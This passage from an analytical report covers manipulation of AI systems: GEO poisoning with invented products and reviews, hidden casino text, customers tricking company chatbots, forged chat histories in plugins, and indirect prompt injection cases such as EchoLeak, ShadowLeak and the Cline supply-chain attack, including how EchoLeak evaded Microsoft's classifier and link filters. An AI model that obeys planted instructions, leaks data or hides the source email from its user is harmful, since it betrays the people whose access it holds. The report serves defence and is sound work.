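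On March 15, 2026, China's consumer rights day, an annual television exposé showed how this trade works. Someone entered an invented smart wristband into GEO software, which within minutes wrote and published more than ten articles with exaggerated specifications and fake reviews. When users asked for a health wristband, some AI platforms included the invented one in their recommendations.

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily investigation, describes other examples. An obscure liquor brand placed articles on small websites claiming that it had scored higher than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several AI platforms then named it among the country's top ten. Marketers also invented a doctor at a leading hospital to give health advice, and wrote false reviews that influenced people's choice of coffee machine.

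The vendor usually starts by listing questions a customer might ask and putting them to chatbots. It notes that the client's brand is missing from the answers, publishes its articles, and asks again. If the brand now appears with the desired description, the vendor considers the job done. Vendors publish mainly through news sites that accept payment, which they believe models give more weight, and through bloggers' accounts on large portals, which are cheaper and accept material that a news site would reject. Their most eager clients are small or new brands and sellers of health products and cosmetics, where margins are high and standards are loose.

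*从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026) divides the trade into monitoring how AI tools describe a brand, improving the brand's real content, and fabricating evidence. Prices run from 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan. One removals company paid several thousand yuan, opened the accounts the vendor asked for and posted articles for nearly a month, but it didn't appear in any AI answer and struggled to get a refund.

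Other buyers get publicity they can't use because it is false. One logistics company opened in 2024, but its vendor published articles about its tenth anniversary and a factory of more than 200 square metres that it didn't have. Those claims are now on the web under the company's name, and a chatbot may repeat them to a customer who knows they are false.

Nobody can honestly guarantee a place in an AI answer. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl invented a company and, in its best result, got models to recommend it in 100% of test runs. But when Fractl asked the same question twice, roughly half of the suggested brands changed. A vendor who sends a client a screenshot of a successful answer may have asked several times to get it.

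### China's response

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, launched a campaign against AI abuses, with "AI data poisoning" as one of its main targets. In April 2026 nearly 40 media outlets, industry bodies, universities and technology companies signed a voluntary initiative for responsible GEO, pledging to oppose poisoning and low-quality content. Even so, reporters for 北京青年报 found in June that the exposé had made the business better known. Vendors had changed their wording, and a service that used to promise to influence a model's answers now offered to improve the "accuracy" of the model's representation of the brand.

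Chinese law already covers much of this. Zhang Dezhi, of the China Advertising Association, says the advertising law covers false or disguised promotion, and the unfair competition law covers misleading customers or attacking a rival's reputation. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, thinks the legal boundary is clear and depends on whether the information is false, even when it is flattering. In Fu's view, prosecutions are rare because few officials understand this kind of publicity yet, and many people who sell it don't realise they are breaking the law.

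Proof is also hard to collect. Lian Yunbo, of a government research institute for information technology, explains that each article may look like a normal advertisement, and only the whole batch reveals the plan. By the time an investigator asks the chatbot, its answer may have changed. The advertiser can blame the vendor, the vendor can claim it only optimised content, and the AI platform can say it only collected what was on the web.

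According to Zhang, DeepSeek now relies first on government sites, officially registered brand sites and central media, uses licensed local and trade media to back them up, and treats unlicensed bloggers as high-risk. This ranking should weaken the cheapest campaigns, but it does less to stop vendors who already pay licensed news sites to run their articles, and may send them more business. Some people in the news industry want the government to go further, with a whitelist of approved sources. This would benefit the listed media but might hurt small manufacturers with accurate websites.

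### Casino advertisements that only software reads

In December 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found promotions for 35 gambling sites hidden in three websites that had no visible connection to gambling. Antipov (2026) reports in *Чёрное SEO нового поколения. Злоумышленники научились продвигать казино через ответы ИИ* that the text was in 13 languages and aimed mainly at people in Britain and Australia. One site contained about 140 extra blocks of text, which the page's styling code moved far off the screen or shrank to a single pixel. This hid the text from visitors but not from an AI agent reading the code.

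The hidden text contained no explicit commands to a model. It promised fast payouts, gave promotional codes and invited readers to visit the casinos, as gambling advertisements do. Unit 42 classes this as a mixture of GEO and indirect prompt injection, but almost none of the text is an instruction meant for a machine, so it is closer to grooming. A filter that looks for commands would probably let it through.

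There is no evidence yet that it worked. Unit 42 has not confirmed that any AI answer recommended the casinos or sent them a gambler, and false facts in hidden text rarely worked in Chen and colleagues' tests. The owners of the host sites may be the more certain victims. Some of the hidden links pointed to the sites of a museum and a storage company, which attackers may have hacked, though nobody has established who controlled the three original sites. A business could be advertising casinos to every AI tool that reads its website without its staff noticing.

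Some companies promote themselves through prompt manipulation. Microsoft (2026) found links containing commands for an assistant to remember a particular firm as the best choice.

### Where honest GEO ends

Most of what marketers do for AI search is legitimate, and a company that does none of it leaves others to describe it. The pairs below apply Google's published rules and lessons from the Chinese cases to the hotel group and Ostrel Valves.

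| Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|
| Ostrel publishes its valves' test results and names the laboratory | Ostrel publishes a "national ranking" with invented scores that put it first |
| Ostrel names the engineer who checked its safety advice | Ostrel invents a professor who recommends its valves |
| The hotel group puts its cancellation terms in a tab that opens when a guest clicks | The hotel group hides praise for itself off the screen, where only software reads it |
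| The hotel group gives each of its six hotels a page with its own rooms and directions | The hotel group generates hundreds of near-identical pages for towns where it has no hotel |
| The hotel group pays for an article with a clear advertising label | The hotel group pays for an article that poses as an independent review |
| The hotel group asks guests to review their stay | The hotel group writes the reviews |

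A true claim can still be deceptive if its source is disguised. Suppose the hotel group pays a stranger to praise its clean rooms on Reddit, and the rooms really are clean. The comment would pass Fu's test because it contains nothing false. But it would mislead someone who asks a chatbot for advice, since the chatbot would present an advertisement as a guest's opinion.

Google's rules are based more on purpose and presentation than on truth. They forbid hidden text even if it is accurate. They also count giving away a product in exchange for a review with a link as link spam, unless the link carries a tag that stops it from improving the seller's ranking. A hotel that offers bloggers a free weekend for such reviews can therefore break the rules even if the reviews are truthful. But many of the listed examples would not obviously cover a single well-written page with one false statement, which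 may be enough for grooming in a data void.

### Google's spam policy and its limits

Google added the wording on AI answers to its spam policy on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The wording covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google uses automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers to find violations, and it can demote or remove offending sites.

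This gives Google a clear basis for removing a website full of fake rankings. It helps much less against a false phone number in a Yelp review, because the penalty applies to the site and Google can't realistically remove Yelp. Google's rule against borrowing another site's reputation exempts press release services and websites designed for user-generated content, such as forums and comment sections. These exemptions are sensible, since a forum would otherwise be penalized for its worst user's posts, but they also cover some of the cheapest places to plant a claim.

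In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) cites Cornell Tech research on the difficulty of enforcing Google's spam policy at the source. The short plugs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment illustrate the problem, because a single comment of that length looks much like what real customers write. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so a site Google has demoted may still appear in the answers of an assistant that searches the web another way.

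Google could avoid much of the problem with phone numbers without detecting any spam. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told The Washington Post that Google should take contact details only from the vetted business data it already holds. Ray also thought people would be safer if AI Overviews did not appear for such searches. Companies like Instamart would still be a problem because they have no number to give.

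### Could a competitor smear a firm this way?

A competitor could harm Ostrel with the methods the wristband's promoters used, publishing the false story about its safety certificate in a few seemingly unconnected places and waiting for search tools to find it. Lian calls the result "synthetic consensus", in which many sources appear to agree because one person wrote them all. The cost would be small, judging by the $14 that Liu and colleagues paid their vendor.

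None of the investigations described here confirmed a case of a competitor doing this to a named company. Fu says inventing bad news about a rival may break the law, but gives no example. The closest case is the liquor brand, whose false ranking placed it above two named competitors but did not accuse them of anything.

The experiments don't settle the question either, because Chen and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tested whether planted text could get something recommended. A model might be more cautious about an accusation against a real company than about praise for an unknown product. It might also be less cautious, since an assistant advising a buyer has reason to mention any possible safety problem, and even a hedged mention can get Ostrel dropped from a shortlist.

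Smears may be rare because they are a poor investment in many markets. If 20 firms sell similar valves, a competitor that damages Ostrel shares the gain with 18 others, but it keeps every sale it wins by promoting itself. When only two suppliers bid for a contract, the one that smears its rival gets the whole gain. Such a smear would also be hard to discover, because the buyer sees the model's answer in a private conversation, drops Ostrel and never explains why.

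## Customers who manipulate a company's own chatbot

A customer can try to influence a company's own chatbot using only the chat window on the company's website. This is called direct prompt injection. Unlike people who plant text on the web, the customer doesn't have to wait for an AI tool to find it.

### How a customer's message competes with the company's instructions

A company gives its chatbot a system prompt, instructions that customers normally don't see. In its prompt, the hotel group might tell the model to answer questions about the six hotels, quote only published rates and pass refund requests to the front desk. If a guest then claims to be the group's sales manager and writes that the rule on rates doesn't apply today, the model can't check who the guest is.

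Developers train models to follow the system prompt over a user's messages, but this training is more likely to fail when the system prompt is vague. Developers also train models to be helpful, and a vague prompt has no rule that clearly forbids the user's request. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from 219 live chatbots for *When AI Meets the Web*. Of these prompts, 36% told the model to act as a positive sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks.

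### What people try to get out of a chatbot

Some customers manipulate a chatbot only to get an embarrassing screenshot. In 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot wrote a poem calling DPD the worst company in the world, according to Alhena's *Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

Other customers want a promise, a discount or a refund. In December 2023 Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in Watsonville, California, to accept one dollar for a new Tahoe worth $58,195 and to describe the offer as legally binding. The dealer never honoured the offer, according to Cut the SaaS's *Chatbot Case Study*. The Decoder reported that the chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, was out of service afterwards.

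A third aim is to extract the system prompt or the documents behind the chatbot. Of the prompts Kaya and colleagues collected, 76% were minor, non-sensitive variations on standard templates. But an attacker can still learn from a prompt which rules to work around, and leaked documents can do more harm. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past conversations with customers.

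Other people just want free computing. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) describes outsiders who get a company's support chatbot to do work for them while the company pays the model provider.

### Discounts, accounts and data in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour persuading the company's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the order's comments. KOCPC, a technology blog, puts the order at more than £8,000 and says the customer threatened to go to the small claims court. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The story rests on that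 one post, but it shows why the checkout mattered more than the chatbot, which could write something that looked like a code but could not make it work.

Attackers caused a far larger loss by taking over Instagram accounts through a support tool that could make account changes. In May 2026, Telegram users shared instructions for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset other people's passwords. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that people advertised stolen account names for sale.

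The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Meta discovered the breach on May 31, more than six weeks after it began on April 17. SecurityWeek notes that the total is an upper limit because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

This was probably not prompt injection. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code that should have checked whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account. If so, a model immune to manipulation would not have prevented the attack, because the attackers didn't need to override any instructions. They asked for a reset link, and the system sent it to the address they gave.

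Most of the other recent cases are demonstrations by security researchers:

- Researchers at Cybernews used a single 400-character prompt to get sensitive information out of Lenovo's support chatbot, as reported by Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*.
- The security company Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example, and connected it to a test customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes the result. The injection no longer works, and it earned an $8,000 bounty, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*.
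- Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Some would email a transcript of the chat without properly checking who had asked, which let De Ceukelaire send a phishing message from the company's own address, writes Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*.

Confirmed losses from direct prompt injection are much harder to find than demonstrations of it. This may be because customers rarely profit from it, or because companies don't publicise refunds they should not have made.

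### Forged chat histories

Many small businesses install a chatbot plugin, a ready-made add-on that connects their website to a commercial model, instead of building their own chatbot. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 of these plugins. They found the code of at least one on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025.

Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, did not verify the chat history. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster on the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported eight of 20 plugins and over 1,500 websites. The later study covers more sites, but not all of them had a working chatbot. Kaya and colleagues could chat on 125 of the 200 they visited.

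The model needs to see the conversation history each time it writes a reply. The eight plugins kept that history in the customer's browser and accepted whatever the browser returned. A customer with some technical skill could add a reply that the chatbot never wrote, perhaps one that granted a discount. With seven of the eight plugins, the customer could also add a false system message, which the model would treat as coming from the company.

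Forged messages defeat the training that ranks the company's instructions above the customer's, because the forged text carries the company's label. Kaya and colleagues tested this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking directly for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, compared with 56% for a forged system message and 55% for a forged chatbot reply.

They then built a copy of a water-bottle shop's chatbot and attacked it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The loose system prompt in the table set no firm limits, while the strict one forbade unrelated tasks and specifically ruled out coding. The table's figures are averages across the models, with ten attempts for each combination.

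| What the attacker wanted | Ordinary message, loose prompt | Ordinary message, strict prompt | Forged reply, loose prompt | Forged reply, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | 28% | 1% | 41% | 42% |
| Computer code, which the shop had no reason to provide | 10% | 0% | 59% | 15% |
| A message to the shop's staff containing a malicious link | 37% | 37% | 48% | 71% |

Stricter wording worked well against customers who could only type and were trying to get text from the chatbot, but it did not stop them from misusing the tool that sent messages to staff. The 37% average covers eleven models, of which the three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time and the other seven almost never did. All of these models now have successors, but a shop that installed its plugin in 2025 and has not updated it since may still be running one of them.

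Kaya and colleagues told the plugins' developers about the forged histories in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin, used by about half of the affected websites, had moved the history to its own servers. The developer of the second most popular plugin left the flaw in place because some customers' set-ups rely on editing messages, but the plugin now logs a warning. By the study's counts, roughly 5,700 websites were using the seven unrepaired plugins in April 2025.

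Some leaks happen without manipulation. Landerer and colleagues found that three plugins, used on more than 500 websites, sent the system prompt to every visitor's browser. On more than 250 university websites, three plugins exposed the exact text of documents that administrators had uploaded.

A customer could also manipulate a shop's chatbot through a product review. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the shop's own pages, including customer reviews, into the model's input. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops and found 13 whose chatbots repeated details from reviews. Instructions in a review would be indirect prompt injection and could affect every later customer who asked about that product.

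### What the chatbot is allowed to do

When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only write text. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and 144 chatbots were using them by April. Of these, 42 had tools their owners had made, such as order tracking.

If somebody finds a message that gets past the hotel group's system prompt one time in ten and sends it 200 times, they will succeed about 20 times. How much damage those successes do depends on what the group has connected to the chatbot.

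| What the chatbot may do | What 20 successes produce | Cost to the hotel group |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | 20 screenshots promising a free night | Embarrassment, and perhaps an argument with one guest |
| Issue a £50 voucher | 20 working vouchers | £1,000, and more if the message spreads |
| Change or cancel a booking | 20 cancelled stays belonging to other guests, at £400 each | £8,000 in bookings, and 20 people without a room |

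Each voucher is capped at £50, but the chatbot can issue any number of them. Unauthorised booking changes are worse because they harm guests who never used the chatbot. Ordinary software can limit the chatbot's permissions regardless of what the model writes, which would prevent most of the harm. For instance, if the booking system required guests to log in before changing anything, an attacker could cancel only their own room.

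### Who answers for the chatbot's promises

In the best-known ruling on chatbot promises, the customer did not manipulate the chatbot, although Alhena lists the case alongside those of Chevrolet and DPD. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and claimed the reduction, but did not receive it.

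In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

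Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to prove that:

- the company owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it was careless in making the statement
- they reasonably relied on it
- relying on it cost them money.

A customer who deliberately tricked a chatbot would mainly have trouble showing that they reasonably relied on its statement. Bakke is unlikely to have believed that a dealer would sell a new car for a dollar, and someone who poses as the hotel group's sales manager knows that the permission is false. Such a customer would also have trouble claiming damages, because the tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong answer. On that basis, the British customer who got the deposit back would have little left to claim.

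That customer might do better by arguing that there was a contract. Hinojosa relies on apparent authority, the rule that a business can be bound by what it leads customers to believe its representative may do. On this view, a shop that puts a chatbot under its own name in an official support channel should keep the chatbot's promises. The rule protects reasonable belief, so it shouldn't help an impostor. Haggling is not fraud, though, and a guest who politely asks a hotel's chatbot for a better rate and gets 15% off has good reason to think the offer is real. A customer who spends an hour pushing a chatbot towards 80% off falls somewhere in between, and none of these authorities settles that case.

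Companies sometimes pay without a ruling. In 2026 BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car after confusing the price with his loan balance, again through no fault of the customer. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after a call from the broadcaster CBC, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026).

British guidance is consistent with *Moffatt*. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

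The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, takes a similar view. It concluded in July 2026 that a business may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if the business adopted or authorised them, or presented them as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that damages may be lower where claimants contributed to their own loss, so a customer who manipulated the chatbot might recover less. But the taskforce's consultation left out contract formation, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains, so it offers little guidance on whether a business must honour a coupon code its chatbot was manipulated into offering.

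A Chinese court went further in the company's favour. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user named Liang false information and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise was not binding because AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, City News Service reports. The January 2026 judgment is final because neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. However, the case concerned an AI developer's own chatbot, and a shop that uses a chatbot to speak to its customers is in a weaker position to disown what the chatbot writes.

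A company that claims a customer tricked its chatbot also has to prove it. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract with passengers and failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy. A shop's chat records might not provide the proof it needs. When Kaya and colleagues tested the eight plugins with unverified histories, none showed forged messages in its dashboard. The shop's own log could therefore make it look as if a manipulated chatbot had offered the discount unprompted.

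## Instructions hidden in the pages, emails and links an assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the chat window leaves instructions in text that someone's assistant will read, then waits for that person to ask the assistant for something. This can give the attacker access to more than a customer's message to a public chatbot would, because an employee's assistant can often open whatever the employee can, while a public chatbot can only do what its owner lets strangers do.

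### From an email to a leak

Suppose someone in the hotel group's finance team has an assistant connected to their mailbox and the group's shared files. An outsider sends them what looks like a routine note from a linen supplier. The outsider has added instructions near the bottom, in text too faint to notice, for an AI assistant to find the payroll file and send some of it to an outside web address.

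On Thursday the employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails. The software fetches them and adds them to the context, next to the employee's request. The model should only summarise the linen note, but this time it follows the hidden lines as if they were a request. It has the employee's access to the payroll file, so it opens the file and sends part of it to the outsider. It also gives the employee a good summary of the emails.

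An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make an assistant open a payroll file without stealing a password. The file server's records then show that the file was opened from the account of someone with permission to read it. Ordinary access controls are little help against this, because they check which account is making a request, not whether the request originated with the account's owner or an attacker.

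### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple way to spot assistants at risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

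The finance assistant has all three. An assistant that searches the web but can't open the group's files has no private data to leak, and an outsider can't plant instructions for one that reads only what trusted staff have written.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An assistant can meet it without permission to send email, because a web address can carry data to the server that receives the request. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can be enough.

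Companies can also create the combination by accident. A mailbox alone meets two of the conditions, because its contents are private and anyone can send email to it. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. No supplier is responsible for the combination, although each can fix its own product.

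Other kinds of harm need fewer conditions. The white text that kept Ostrel Valves off a shortlist did its damage by changing the assistant's answer, so the attack didn't need access to private data or a way to send it out.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and it can read the emails and files that its user can.

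*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot in which the attacker sent an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

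Aim's researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the attacker's email.

Microsoft already had a defence at each stage. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the software loaded images only from approved domains. The researchers got past the classifier by writing the email as if to a human colleague. They found a type of link that the filter missed, and sent the image request through one of Microsoft's own approved services. The email also got Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the only unusual thing the employee would have seen was a broken image.

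Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of EchoLeak in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

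No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no bad actor had accessed sensitive user data. That is probably right, but a victim would have been unlikely to notice an attack, so the statement depends heavily on what Microsoft could see in its own records.

Only the researchers are known to have carried out EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case of someone weaponizing prompt injection to take data from an AI system in real use. Willison lists 14 earlier exploits of this kind, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Amazon and Slack. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. The models could still follow a stranger's instructions after those fixes.

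### Email and coding assistants

A demonstration called ShadowLeak used the same idea against ChatGPT's deep-research agent when it was connected to Gmail. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive data and send it out by visiting a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, not the employee's computer, so a company that monitored its own browsers and laptops might have found no trace of the leak.

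Coding assistants are an attractive target because a developer's computer often holds credentials for other systems. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a late-2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel lettering on a web page that looked like a technical guide. Google's Gemini model, which runs the tool, read the page, collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace, and sent them through a browser to a malicious site.

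In February 2026, an attacker did something similar to Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant. Cline's project on the code-sharing site GitHub used a bot running on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. The public can file these reports, so a stranger could write text that the bot would read.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against the bot, and a weakness in the project's automated build system, to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software. On February 17 they released an unauthorised version. Over eight hours, it installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant the developers hadn't asked for, on every machine that updated, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

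Cline revoked the credential the same day. The company said OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. But the attacker could just as easily have published malware under Cline's name, so the harm was limited mainly by what the attacker chose to install.

The security researcher Adnan Khan had publicly disclosed the flaw eight days earlier, on February 9. An investigation called *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test and exploited it before he published. If so, the attacker may already have had the credential by February 9, and Cline would have needed to cancel every credential the bot could have exposed, as well as repair the bot.

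Prompt injection was only the first step of the attack. Snyk notes that the rest relied on well-understood weaknesses in build systems and credentials. If the bot had been given no route to those credentials, the worst result might have been some incorrectly sorted bug reports.

Attackers used an internal AI tool in the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but the theft doesn't belong with these cases. After a series of fake job interviews, they took over an engineer's computer with malware disguised as a coding test. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they then used the AI tool from that computer to help gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they drained the wallets with stolen credentials. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack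 exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the AI tool was the only new element. Neither account mentions hidden instructions or any other prompt manipulation, which the attackers may not have needed because they could already use the tool from the engineer's computer.

### What people hide in web pages

The demonstrations show what a skilled attacker can do, but not how often anyone tries. To find out, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 release for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of these attacks. They then checked the matches to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection, such as tutorials.

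They confirmed that 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, contained instructions aimed at AI systems. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table groups the instructions by apparent purpose, and some appear in more than one group.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
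| Expose AI visitors, for example by getting them to include a telltale word | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain confidential information | 13 |

Data theft, the aim of nearly all the demonstrations, is rare. Of the 13 instructions meant to extract secrets, nine were aimed at a system prompt and only four at other secrets. Promotion is far more common and includes 48 attempts to help a job candidate, similar to the CV in David C's example.

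In the Common Crawl data, the websites' own operators, rather than intruders, were responsible for 80.6% of the instructions, while comments and other posts by users accounted for 1.8%. Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that crawl their sites, but the instructions can still affect a business if its research assistant visits one of those pages and returns nonsense.

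These instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages in four different formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, probably because removing the formatting also removes the signs that part of the page was hidden. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how an agent with access to email or payments would behave.

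Google published a similar conclusion in April 2026, based on its own search of Common Crawl. The instructions it found were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they looked like amateur experiments. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

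Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise could involve only a small number of pages. The security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### Why demonstrations and real attacks look so different

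ShadowLeak worked in 100% of its tests, while typical instructions from the web worked in 1.6%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk to a particular company.

Researchers choose one product, study its defences and can keep adjusting their hidden instructions until the attack works. They have little reason to publish failed attempts. By the time they announce a success, the supplier has often fixed the flaw, as Microsoft had with EchoLeak. A demonstration is therefore good evidence that a type of attack is possible, but not that the same attack will work next month.

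The web searches have the opposite bias, because Khodayari and colleagues and Google both started from known phrases and so were likely to find clumsy attacks and miss careful ones. Aim's researchers avoided suspicious wording and sent their text by email, which Common Crawl doesn't collect. A website can also show hidden instructions only to certain AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler.

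The risk from ordinary browsing therefore seems low for now, at least with a capable model. It is harder to estimate the risk from an attacker who targets one company and tailors instructions to the assistant it uses. The Cline case shows that such attacks happen, but one case can't show how common they are. Google expects more of them, because an attacker who gains control of an AI system can now do more with it, and attackers can use AI agents to attempt attacks with less effort.

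### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were using prompt manipulation in "Summarize with AI" buttons to add themselves to assistants' memories.

Most major assistants accept links that fill in the user's first message. A company can use one on its website to offer readers a quick summary of an article, but it can also add other instructions to the message. In the cases Microsoft found, companies asked for a summary and then told the assistant to remember them, usually as trusted sources or authorities on their subjects. A reader who clicked the link would see the summary and might never read the rest of the message.

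This text arrives as the user's own message, so, like the forged chat histories, it already carries a more trusted label than an instruction hidden in a web page.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law, software and recipes. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to save entire passages of marketing copy, including product features and selling points.

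Microsoft traced the companies' method to free tools, including a ready-made software package called CiteMET. Its promoters describe such tools as a growth hack for appearing in AI answers. Website plugins also let a marketing department add the button without writing any code. Some of the people who installed these tools may not have thought of this as an attack.

A saved recommendation could also benefit people other than the company that planted it. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a site as reliable may do the same with whatever strangers write there.

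### How one click can affect a contract

An assistant's memory consists of notes the software keeps between conversations, recording details such as a user's job, preferred writing style or current projects. The software can add these notes to the context of later conversations, where the model treats them as the user's own facts and preferences. A saved note can therefore keep affecting answers until somebody deletes it.

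Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical chief financial officer (CFO) who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Besides the request for a summary, the button's link contains a claim, addressed to the assistant, that Relecloud, a fictitious company, is the best cloud provider for large businesses. Weeks later, the CFO asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers for a major investment. The assistant produces a detailed analysis that strongly favours Relecloud, and the CFO's company signs a contract worth millions.

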